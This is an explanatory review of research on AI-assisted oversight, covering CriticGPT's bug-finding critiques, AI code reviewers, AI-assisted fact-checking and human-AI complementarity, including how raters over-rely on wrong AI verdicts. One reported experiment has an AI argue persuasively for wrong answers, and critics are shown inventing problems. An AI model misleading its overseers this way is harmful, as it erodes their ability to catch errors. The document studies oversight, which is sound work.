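McAleese and colleagues tried a similar comparison on code. In the 10% of cases where their largest classifier, trained to recognise programs with planted bugs, was most confidently wrong, a critic model still named the bug about 54% of the time. They tentatively conclude that such a classifier doesn't capture all the information a model has, which makes the gap between detecting and naming errors hard to measure.

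### Training a critic on planted bugs

The critic in the code study was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained with RLHF to write critiques. Its training data came mainly from "tampering", in which contractors planted bugs in programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and had to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

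This is a mild requirement. If the critic finds a bug with probability p on each attempt, it misses the bug at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic finds half the time therefore meets the requirement 87.5% of the time, and one that it finds 90% of the time still meets it 27% of the time. The check therefore removed mainly obvious bugs. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce it strictly, but they say it made the bugs noticeably harder to find for both themselves and the critics.

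The same contractor then compared four critiques of the edited program, three written by models and one made up of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it named the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it contained a trivial complaint or an invented problem. The contractor also gave each critique an overall quality score, which the reward model learned to predict.

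Planting bugs made the critiques easier to judge. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when they compared critiques of ordinary answers with no known bug, and critics trained only on unedited programs did much worse in the researchers' automatic tests. The drawback is that the critic learns to look for the errors that contractors plant. According to McAleese and colleagues, it learned to leave out many types of error that occur in real answers but were rare among the planted bugs.

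### Trading missed bugs against false claims

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention any particular bug, but also more likely to include a false claim. Training made CriticGPT cautious, so it made fewer false claims than ChatGPT but could also leave out more problems. The researchers adjusted this balance with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search.

Each comment in a critique starts by quoting a piece of the program. The search forces the model to begin a quotation and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces another quotation after each, samples four continuations of both, and repeats this until there have been four rounds. The first round gives 4 critiques and the other three give 8 each, for a total of 28. The search returns the one with the highest value of:

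reward model's score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has a reward score of 1.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 0.7 and quotes four. With a length modifier of 0.1, their totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique is selected. With a modifier of 0.2, the totals are 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one is selected. A higher modifier therefore produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false claims. The standard version of CriticGPT used a middle setting that produced about four comments.

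McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance between missed errors and false claims would help raters most. Changing the modifier trades one for the other, like moving the criterion in signal detection theory. Only a better critic, or a person who removes the critic's false claims, can reduce both.

### Critics compared with contractors

CriticGPT and an ordinary version of ChatGPT both caught many more planted bugs than the contractors, who had years of Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. They add that it must be possible to find people who would outperform the critics.

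The comparison is not entirely even. The test bugs came from the same procedure as the training bugs, which helped CriticGPT, but contractors had checked many of them against an earlier critic, which made them harder for models.

On natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a contractor's 62.8% of the time. A 95% confidence interval would be about 58% to 67%. The contractors didn't know who had written the critiques, and they had a description of the known bug for comparison. The length of the critiques may still have influenced them, as it influenced raters in earlier experiments. In one part of the training data, model critiques averaged about 310 tokens and human ones about 126. But contractors had instructions to favour concise critiques, which should have limited the effect of length.

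In one of the paper's examples, CriticGPT made both a useful comment and a poor one about a program written by ChatGPT. The task, from Perry and colleagues' security experiment, was to write a program that opens files only from a folder called "safedir". ChatGPT's program checked that the file's location started with that name. CriticGPT pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name, such as "safedir-old", would also pass. But it criticized the program for opening files only for reading, which is all the task seems to need. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the issues it raised besides the folder check.

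In a third condition, contractors started from the critic's comments. They often kept or deleted comments, and less often reworded them or added their own. Their reviews covered substantially more of the serious problems than unaided contractors' reviews did, but no more than the critic's. They contained fewer invented problems than the critic's reviews but more than unaided ones. So the contractors mainly helped by removing false claims, which the search could do only by also losing true ones. Other contractors preferred these joint reviews to unaided ones 60.4% of the time, about as often as they preferred the critic's reviews.

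### Answers first rated flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a contractor had rated flawless. When the critic named a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that had been rated flawless.

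The 24% covers only answers in which the critic named a problem, while the 6% covers all answers rated flawless, so the critic didn't necessarily quadruple the number of errors found. If the critic named a problem in 250 of 1,000 answers rated flawless, contractors would mark down 24% of the 250, or 60 answers. Second readers without a critic would also mark down 60, which is 6% of the 1,000. If the critic named a problem in 500 answers, contractors would mark down 120, twice as many as second readers would.

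The contractors in the first group had also read an argument that the answer was flawed, and some may have accepted a false one. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), lists as one of CriticGPT's limitations that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing problems the critic invented. Researchers could separate these effects by taking only answers that the critic had criticised, showing the critique to a random half of the contractors, and checking the verdicts against an independent reference.

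### From critiques to verdicts

Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. mainly measured the problems that raters listed. In RLHF, developers use the rater's verdict on the answer, so a critic is useful only if it makes verdicts more accurate. OpenAI began its announcement by claiming that people with help from CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Later in the announcement, OpenAI explains that this is the share of comparisons in which another contractor preferred the critique written with help, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of verdicts.

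Both research teams tried to measure verdicts, and both report the results in an appendix. Saunders and colleagues had raters choose the better of two answers and checked their choices against the combined choices of five unaided raters. Human-written critiques made raters significantly more accurate. Model-written critiques gave small improvements that could have been due to chance, and the team dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. This comparison may have hidden some of the benefit, because if a critique revealed a flaw that all five unaided raters had missed, the experiment counted the better-informed choice as a mistake.

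McAleese and colleagues had a stronger reference for correctness. They collected pairs of programs for difficult competition problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was correct, using a critique of each program but without running the code. The researchers describe the results as "broadly negative", since the critiques brought only a small improvement that wasn't statistically significant. They suspect that the critic was too weak for the task. They had sampled many programs to find a correct one for each hard problem, but the critic had only one attempt at each critique. It was also an early version without the search procedure.

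When raters choose between a correct program and a wrong one, a critic's false claims can cancel out its benefit. Suppose the critic names a serious problem in 60% of wrong programs and 30% of correct ones. A rater picks the program without a named problem, and guesses if the critic names problems in both or neither. The critic names a problem only in the wrong program 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7) and only in the correct one 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3). The rater guesses in the remaining 46% of cases and is right in half of them, so accuracy is 42% + 23% = 65%. If the critic names problems in 60% of correct programs too, accuracy falls to 50%, although it still catches just as many bugs. Experiments that use only faulty programs can't show this effect, because they include no correct programs for the critic to reject.

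McAleese and colleagues didn't train a model on feedback given with a critic's help, which they say would be the ideal test but is expensive. They assume that catching more bugs leads to better training, but note that critics may introduce consistent biases that could make training worse.

Later studies of people's verdicts on AI answers have had mixed results. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people judged an AI's answers and then its critiques. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, the AI was right 46.09% of the time. People were right 53.12% of the time when they critiqued its answers and 56.25% when they critiqued its critiques. All three figures are multiples of 1/128, so the sample may have been as small as 128. The increase from 53.12% to 56.25% would then be four judgements.

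*Confirmation bias* (2025) found, in two studies of human judges, that it is hard to give useful help to people who can already see the output of an AI that is usually right. Assistants that show an answer or a verdict have the same problem. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two candidate answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right but made no significant difference when it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters who saw an AI's judgement were less accurate than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

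### Starting from an AI review

An AI review can also change where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) gave 29 developers small programs to review. The developers had a median of 10 years of programming experience, and all but one were working professionally. The researchers had planted 48 problems in 12 programs, ranging from logic bugs to duplicated code and misleading documentation.

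Each developer was meant to review three programs, each under a different condition. For one program, they worked alone. For another, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4), which they could edit. For the third, they started from a review that named every planted problem. The researchers had written this review but presented it as AI-generated.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
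|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in the review they started from (average) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Of these, kept in the final review (average) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines of code that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Starting from ChatGPT's review made developers' final reviews longer but did not improve the median catch rate for planted problems. ChatGPT's review named an average of 42% of the planted problems, so developers who started from it added very little. If they had searched as well as developers working alone, and their findings had been independent of ChatGPT's, they would have caught about 71% (1 − 0.50 × 0.58).

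ChatGPT and the developers may often have found the same easy problems, in which case the expected figure would be lower. But there is also evidence that the developers searched less widely. Together, those who saw ChatGPT's review commented on fewer lines of code than those working alone, and they tended to keep to the places ChatGPT had mentioned. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own.

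Two other developers rated how serious the problems were, from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, compared with 1.8 for the extra problems that people found without AI and 1.6 for the extra ones from ChatGPT. Some ChatGPT comments praised the code and suggested adding an explanation. The raters agreed only moderately, but both kinds of extra problem were rated significantly less serious than the planted ones.

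The experiment was small. After adjusting for the program and the type of problem, the odds of finding a planted problem were almost the same with and without ChatGPT's review, but the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.5 to about 2. If people caught 50% of the problems without the review, that interval corresponds to catching 33% to 66% with it. GPT-4 is also old, and a stronger model would name more of the problems.

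The results with the complete review suggest what a perfect critic could achieve. Developers kept nearly all of its comments and so caught nearly all the planted problems, but they didn't save time, because they still had to understand and check each comment. Every problem it reported was real, so this condition couldn't show whether developers would have rejected false ones.

### Critics that invent errors

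Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested how often models reject correct code. They used more than 700 programming tasks from standard collections, each with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, judged whether each program met the written requirement, without running any tests. The models often rejected correct programs, an error Jin and Chen call a false negative.

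The models made more mistakes when they also had to explain their verdict and correct the code. They had to give the verdict first, so unless a model reasoned before answering, its explanation came too late to improve the verdict. The fullest instructions also requested an explanation and a correction only if the verdict was "no", which may have encouraged models to find something to correct. A critic's job is to explain what is wrong, so this is a reason to measure its false alarms on correct answers as well as the bugs it catches.

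Jin and Chen propose using a model's correction to check its complaint about a program. Their filter runs the original and corrected programs on the same tests. If the original passes, the complaint was probably false. This works only with good tests, which could catch many of the errors without a critic.

The same gap in measurement affects critics of scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, sometimes by deleting information whose absence a careful reader would notice. General models and two commercial reviewing tools caught between 30 and 71 of the errors.

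| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Comments | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59 | 310 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with thinking | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial tool | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

Systems that caught more errors generally made more comments, as with CriticGPT's longer critiques. But GPT-5.5 caught more errors when it reasoned before answering, even though it made fewer comments (512 rather than 704), so reasoning seems to have made it a better critic. Another AI model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and a person only spot-checked its decisions. We don't know how many of the unmatched comments were false, because Litvak didn't check them and the original papers already had problems.

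Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors. The seven that every system missed were deletions, which fits the finding that AI judges of medical notes detect omissions poorly. Combining the systems would also combine their false claims, and a person would have to read several thousand comments on ten papers.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did check whether comments were correct, by having 45 scientists judge reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. The best-rated human reviewer's comments were correct 92.3% of the time, and the three AI reviewers' comments were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. But the AI reviewers raised more significant issues and at least matched the lowest-rated human reviewer on every measure. The scientists did not judge the decisions that editors would make after reading the comments.

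### AI code review in use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes OpenAI's automatic code reviewer, which checks every pull request at the company and, by October 2025, was also checking more than 100,000 a day from outside. The article says CriticGPT, which Trębacz also worked on, was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The new reviewer can read the whole code repository and run programs. In OpenAI's tests, this access helped it catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

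OpenAI deliberately accepts more missed errors in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues say a comment is worth making when this is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a real bug would waste 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10, a comment is worth making when it has at least a 29% chance of being right. If the problem would waste only 15 minutes, the chance has to be at least 80%. A reviewer designed this way therefore leaves out many possible minor problems. Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice for the automatic checks used in training, where a false alarm takes up nobody's time and missing an error is worse.

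When the reviewer comments, the author changes the code in 52.7% of cases. On pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, the reviewer comments on 36%, and the author changes the code in 46% of those cases. A change shows that the author found the comment persuasive or easy to act on, but not that it was correct. These figures also don't cover errors the reviewer missed. OpenAI measured the catch rate only on problems that people had already identified. When the reviewer used little computing effort, its catch rate fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

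Independent researchers find AI reviews of public code less useful. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 98 closed pull requests that only AI had reviewed, and in 60.2% of them, no more than 30% of the comments were useful. GitHub's Copilot averaged about 20%. The paper attributes developers' abandoning their changes to this noise, but supporting that would require the same figures for merged changes. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) uses 54,791 review comments from open-source projects to study how often developers resolve AI agents' comments, which again measures what developers accept.

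In its article, OpenAI warns that teams could treat a clean AI review as a guarantee. At the company that He and colleagues followed, written comments from human reviewers became rarer as AI reviews became common, though the study didn't show that one caused the other. If an AI reviewer missed 40% of errors and a human reviewer independently missed 50%, together they would miss 20%. If the human stopped looking because the AI found nothing, the miss rate would double to 40%.

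## Fact-checkers working with an AI assistant

A critique gives the rater a conclusion about an answer. If the answer makes a factual claim, an AI assistant can instead just find web pages about it and let the rater decide. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these kinds of help in *Human-AI Complementarity*, first published in October 2025. They also tested whether people are more useful when they check only the claims that an AI is unsure about.

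### People and the AI working separately

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical sentence, from an answer about why lakes turn green, says that nutrients such as phosphorus act as fertilisers for algae. Three raters with special training in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label became the reference answer.

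The raters in the experiment were 475 Prolific workers with no particular skill in fact-checking. They took a short tutorial, passed a quiz and could search the web. They averaged about two and a half minutes on each sentence.

The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict.

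The AI agreed with the reference answer on 87.7% of sentences, and a single crowd worker on 75.1%. The majority verdict of several crowd workers matched it on 80.6% according to the paper's main text, or 84.7% according to its appendix, both below the AI's rate. The paper doesn't report separate miss and false alarm rates, so we can't tell whether people's errors were mostly accepting wrong sentences or doubting correct ones.

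### Combining by confidence

The AI's confidence is measured as the share of its runs that agree with its final verdict. If 20 of 33 usable runs return "accurate", the confidence is 61%. Because there are only two possible verdicts, it can't fall below 50%. The measure was fairly well calibrated, meaning that the AI was right more often when its confidence was higher.

Jain and colleagues set a threshold, accepted the AI's verdict on every sentence above it, and used people's majority verdict on the rest. An invented set of 100 sentences shows why the threshold matters:

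| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI is right on | People are right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 60 | 57 | 51 |
| 63% to 90% | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| 62% or less | 15 | 9 | 11 |

The AI alone gets 86 right and people alone get 80. With a threshold of 62%, people decide only the last 15, and the total correct is 57 + 20 + 11 = 88. With a threshold of 90%, people also decide the middle group, where the AI is better, and the total falls back to 86.

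In the experiment, a threshold of 62% left 280 of the 1,918 sentences to people. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and people were right on 71.3%. The gain over using the AI alone is:

share of sentences given to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those sentences)

The overall gain is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points, which raises accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. That is about 30 more sentences judged correctly. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so it may be smaller on new ones, though other thresholds below 74% also did better than the AI alone.

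With this method, people can't catch errors that the AI is confident about. The AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences above the confidence threshold. Even if people had correctly judged all 280 sentences assigned to them, accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%.

### Nine kinds of help

The researchers then tried to improve people's accuracy on sentences where the AI had low confidence. They divided crowd workers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output. The results below cover the 280 low-confidence sentences and show the average accuracy of individual raters, not majority verdicts.

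For cases where the AI was wrong, the paper reports the performance of the groups that saw verdicts only through a statistical model. The figures marked "about" are estimates calculated from that model's results.

| What raters saw | Accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
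| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, explanation, verdict and confidence | no significant change | 84% | about 46% |
| Verdict and confidence | no significant change | significantly higher | about 53% |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

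When the AI was wrong about a sentence, raters who saw its explanation and verdict were much less accurate than raters without help. They over-relied on the AI even though the tutorial and the screen both warned that it could be wrong. Showing only the explanation or only the verdict also seemed to lower accuracy on these sentences, but the drops were not statistically significant.

Raters who saw only search results and quoted evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Raters who saw two opposing arguments didn't over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit from it either. They had to read twice as much text as any other group, and Jain and colleagues suspect some of them ignored it.

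The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences and wrong on 39.5%, so the effect of an explanation and verdict on overall accuracy was roughly:

0.605 × 14.7 points gained − 0.395 × 16.5 points lost = 2.4 points

Over-reliance therefore cancelled most of the benefit. The same calculation for quoted evidence gives a gain of about 6 points, because raters lost no accuracy when the AI was wrong.

At the accuracy rates in the table, raters who see an explanation and verdict would be more accurate than raters who see only evidence if the AI were right on more than about 74% of the sentences. But at that level the AI alone is about as accurate as the raters it helps, so people add little.

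The evidence that verdicts cause over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The drop in accuracy with an explanation and verdict was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The overall gain from quotations (p = 0.023) was the best of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and it wouldn't be significant under a strict correction for that many tests. Unassisted accuracy is 69.3% in one of the paper's charts, which would reduce the gain from 6 points to 4.

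### Something to check or something to agree with

Quotations alone may help more than a full analysis that includes the same quotations because the analysis also gives a verdict, which the rater can simply adopt. A rater who does so is right exactly as often as the AI, and on these sentences the AI was right less often than an unaided person. Quotations give the rater something to check against the claim but don't settle the matter, so the rater still has to make a judgement.

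The quotations may also have been more reliable than the verdicts. Jain and colleagues classed the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, but it may have found good sources and drawn the wrong conclusion from them. In such cases, removing the conclusion removes the error. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from this and how much from raters thinking harder. Every kind of help did increase the time raters spent on each sentence.

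Explanations can also draw attention away from evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowd workers considered claims from professional fact-checking websites. Each saw an AI's verdict and its certainty, and could click to open two source documents. Some also saw an explanation. Participants named the documents as their most useful source whether or not the AI was right, but they used them less when they had an explanation.

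In early trials, Warren and colleagues asked people to say whether each claim was true, and some read the documents so closely that they ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants instead to choose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, with a limit of five minutes per claim. The early trials suggest that people will check evidence if it is in front of them and they have time. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, where the sources were links to outside pages, people opened one or more of them only 22% to 28% of the time. Because every participant in the main experiment saw a verdict, that experiment doesn't show what people would have done with the documents alone.

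Jain and colleagues repeated three of their conditions, offering raters a bonus equal to an hour's pay if they reached 80% accuracy. The bonus didn't stop raters who saw the AI's explanation and verdict from over-relying on it. Among raters working without AI help, those offered the bonus did better than those who weren't (67.1% against 61.4%) on the sentences the AI got wrong, which were also harder for people.

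### Raters with more practice

To get more verdicts on each sentence, the researchers repeated the evidence condition with 264 people, many of whom could have taken part before. The majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these majority verdicts with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people worked without help.

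The evidence may not account for all of the 2-point difference, because the unassisted verdicts come from the first experiment, when raters had less practice. In a later experiment, unassisted raters from the same pool judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% of the 280 hard ones, up from 67.3%.

Quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference to these raters. Seeing everything the AI produced, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Combining by confidence still worked, reaching 90.3% accuracy when raters had no help and 90.5% when they had quoted evidence.

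Jain and colleagues conclude that the help people need changes as they improve. Practice may explain the improvement, but weaker raters may also have stopped taking part. Either way, an assistant that helps beginners may be useless or harmful to skilled raters, so testing it on crowd workers does not reliably show how it would affect professional fact-checkers.

### Trust in an assistant that is always wrong

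Raters might learn to distrust a bad assistant, but this is harder if nobody tells them when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. Participants answered 30 questions alone, then discussed five of them with an AI and could change their answers. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for.

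In the largest experiment without human advisers, 420 students each had an AI assistant that was either right in all of the first four rounds or wrong in all four. A random half of the students learned the correct answer after each round. In the fifth round, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to a question that the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about.

Some students had a conversation with the AI, and others saw only a one-line message giving its answer. The table shows how often those who had conversations gave up their correct answer in the fifth round.

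| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students became much less willing to follow an assistant that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed it at least as often as one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). In another experiment, participants felt unsure about the last question. Without feedback, 89% adopted the answer of an assistant that had been wrong four times, and 90% adopted the answer of one that had been right four times.

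Yet when the AI disagreed with the students in the first four rounds without feedback, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% if it was false. Resisting about half of the false claims didn't make them trust the assistant less in the fifth round. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. They compared groups, though, and did not check whether the students who resisted most in the early rounds also resisted in the last.

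The one-line messages changed 17% of answers in the fifth round, compared with 42% for conversations. This fits the finding that fact-checkers relied most on a wrong verdict when it came with an explanation. Across the experiments, people who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, but those who reported more expertise in physics, logic or probability were not.

Fact-checkers at work would probably be persuaded less often than these students, because the AI was trying to persuade, and the students couldn't look anything up and earned nothing extra for correct answers. But fact-checkers usually don't learn whether their verdicts were right, so they too may have little reason to change their opinion of an assistant. One remedy would be to mix in claims that already have reference answers and tell fact-checkers how they and the assistant did on them.

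### A search can't settle everything

Combining by confidence works only while people judge some cases better than the AI and the AI's confidence identifies those cases. Jain and colleagues built their AI rater on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which much stronger models have since replaced. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* excluded a set of factual questions from its tests of combined judgement because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of them correctly, so people could add little. Confidence may also be a poor guide on other tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports little average gain from combining by confidence across eight datasets.

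The benefit of quoted evidence may be just as limited. A web page can confirm how much vitamin C is in a strawberry, but a quotation rarely settles whether a new proof is valid or a treatment suits a particular patient. Before quoted evidence could help with questions like these, researchers would have to find out what kind of evidence a rater could check, such as a test result for a program or a line in a patient's record.

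Jain and colleagues also judged each sentence separately. This made reliable reference answers easier to collect, but it can't reveal omissions like those in AI scribes' notes.

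## Human and AI judgement combined on eight oversight tasks

Combining crowd workers' verdicts with an AI's made fact-checking slightly more accurate. Shi and colleagues tested whether combining judgements also helps on a wider range of AI oversight tasks. Complementarity means that people and a model together do better than either does alone, which is possible only if they make different mistakes.

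The study used 3,957 items from eight datasets on facts, reasoning, bias, values and unsafe or deceptive AI behaviour. In one dataset, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. The raters were 416 people from Prolific's pool for AI tasks. Three people judged each item without help, and three others judged it with each of two kinds of AI help, for a total of 35,613 judgements (3,957 × 3 × 3). Shi and colleagues took the most common answer in each set of three as the people's answer.

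Raters answered the questions themselves, and those without help never saw the model's answer, so the study doesn't directly measure how often people miss the model's errors. The closest measure is raters' accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, which is the share of the model's errors that their answers would correct.

### Different mistakes

The table compares people working without help with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a share of all 3,957 items.

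| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

People were right on 62.5% of items (49.8% + 12.7%) and the model on 65.3% (49.8% + 15.5%). Both were wrong on 22.0%, so a perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either people or the model have it, would score 78.0%, 12.7 points better than the model alone. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash in place of Sonnet, a perfect chooser would score 76.6%.

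People and the model were similarly accurate partly because of how Shi and colleagues chose the datasets. They looked for tasks on which a test model scored below 70%, since people can add little to a model that is nearly always right.

People and Sonnet were both wrong on more than the 13.0% of items (37.5% × 34.7%) expected if their mistakes were independent, so they tended to fail on the same ones. But Sonnet's mistakes differed more from people's than from Gemini's. On the items reserved for testing, choosing the correct judgement whenever either Sonnet or Gemini was right would score 74.9%, while doing the same with people and either model would score 78% to 79%.

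No real method could reach these ceilings, because a perfect chooser also benefits from lucky guesses. If two raters toss coins on a two-choice question, each is right half the time, and a perfect chooser between them is right 75% of the time. The Attune dataset comes close to this case. Raters had to say which of two AI replies a user had preferred, without seeing the earlier conversation. On its test items, people were right 46.1% of the time and Sonnet 53.4%, but a perfect chooser would score 70.4%.

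The differences were more systematic on household tasks that named specific objects and actions, where people were more cautious than Sonnet. People correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only 2 that people accepted. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that people refused, compared with 1 the other way around.

### Two kinds of help

Shi and colleagues adapted both kinds of help from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an earlier study by Yuzheng Xu and colleagues. In the first kind, Sonnet gave its three most likely answers, each with a short reason, and the rater chose one. The earlier study showed raters two answers, and they tended to choose the first even when the second was right, so Shi and colleagues shuffled the answers and hid the model's confidence in each.

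In the second kind, Gemini split the task into parts and measured its confidence in each part by the agreement among repeated answers, as in the fact-checking study. Where confidence was high, it filled in an answer that the rater could edit. It left the other parts to the rater. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

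The second method was meant to direct people's effort to the parts where the model was unsure. On CulturalBench, a dataset of questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing the model's work.

### The same average with fewer corrections

Neither kind of help changed overall accuracy much, but both changed which items people got right.

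| | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the model was wrong | Accuracy where the model was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5% | 36.7% | 76% |
| Three answers from Sonnet | 61.7% | 20.6% | 84% |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5% | 36.2% | 78% |
| Task split by Gemini | 64.5% | 21.8% | 89% |

As with the radiologists, overall accuracy is an average of accuracy on the items the model got right and accuracy on those it got wrong, weighted by how often the model is right. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items. People without help corrected 36.7% of these errors, or 12.7% of all items. With three candidate answers they corrected 20.6%, or about 7.1% of all items, so the number of corrections fell from about 500 to about 280. On the items Sonnet got right, people with the candidate answers did better, by about 4.8% of all items. In overall accuracy, this gain hid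 most of the 5.6% loss on the items Sonnet got wrong.

The three answers made almost no difference to overall accuracy, but they raised the share of items that both people and the model got wrong from 22.0% to about 27.6%. Even always choosing the better of the two judgements would therefore score only about 72%, down from 78%. Training a model on the verdicts of raters with this help would reward more of the model's own mistakes.

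Help also led raters to approve more unsafe plans in the household robot dataset. They approved 10.3% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, 18.8% with three candidate answers, and 15.1% with the task split into parts. They became more accurate on safe plans, so part of the change may be a greater readiness to approve, which signal detection theory would describe as a higher criterion.

Raters still followed the model's top choice when its ranking was hidden. On Attune, when Sonnet's top choice was wrong and another candidate was right, only 16% of raters who picked a listed candidate chose the right one, compared with the 50% expected from picking between the two replies at random. The model's reasons probably revealed its ranking, since a model is likely to argue better for the answer it ranks first.

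In one Attune conversation, a user asked whether music can have bad effects, and the two replies listed the same four points. One reply ended with a question about a film the user had seen. The user preferred that reply, as did all three raters who judged without AI help. Sonnet criticized the question as out of place without earlier context, and all three raters who read its reasons chose the other reply. The criticism was fair given what the raters could see, so Shi and colleagues don't count the case as proof of bad reasoning.

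### Large gains and losses on single datasets

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The table leaves out the two datasets on deceptive behaviour and covers only the test items of the other six.

| Task | No help | Three answers | Task split | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about cultures (CulturalBench) | 71.0% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 72.8% | 67.0% |
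| Which reply a user preferred (Attune) | 46.1% | 50.2% | 44.7% | 53.4% | 48.8% |
| Household robot safety (SafeAgent) | 84.7% | 82.6% | 84.1% | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 39.9% | 41.6% | 48.3% | 49.2% | 47.1% |
| Facts that need a web search (FACTS) | 80.4% | 53.3% | 76.7% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| When to treat groups differently (Diff-Aware) | 37.9% | 69.0% | 72.4% | 84.5% | 72.4% |

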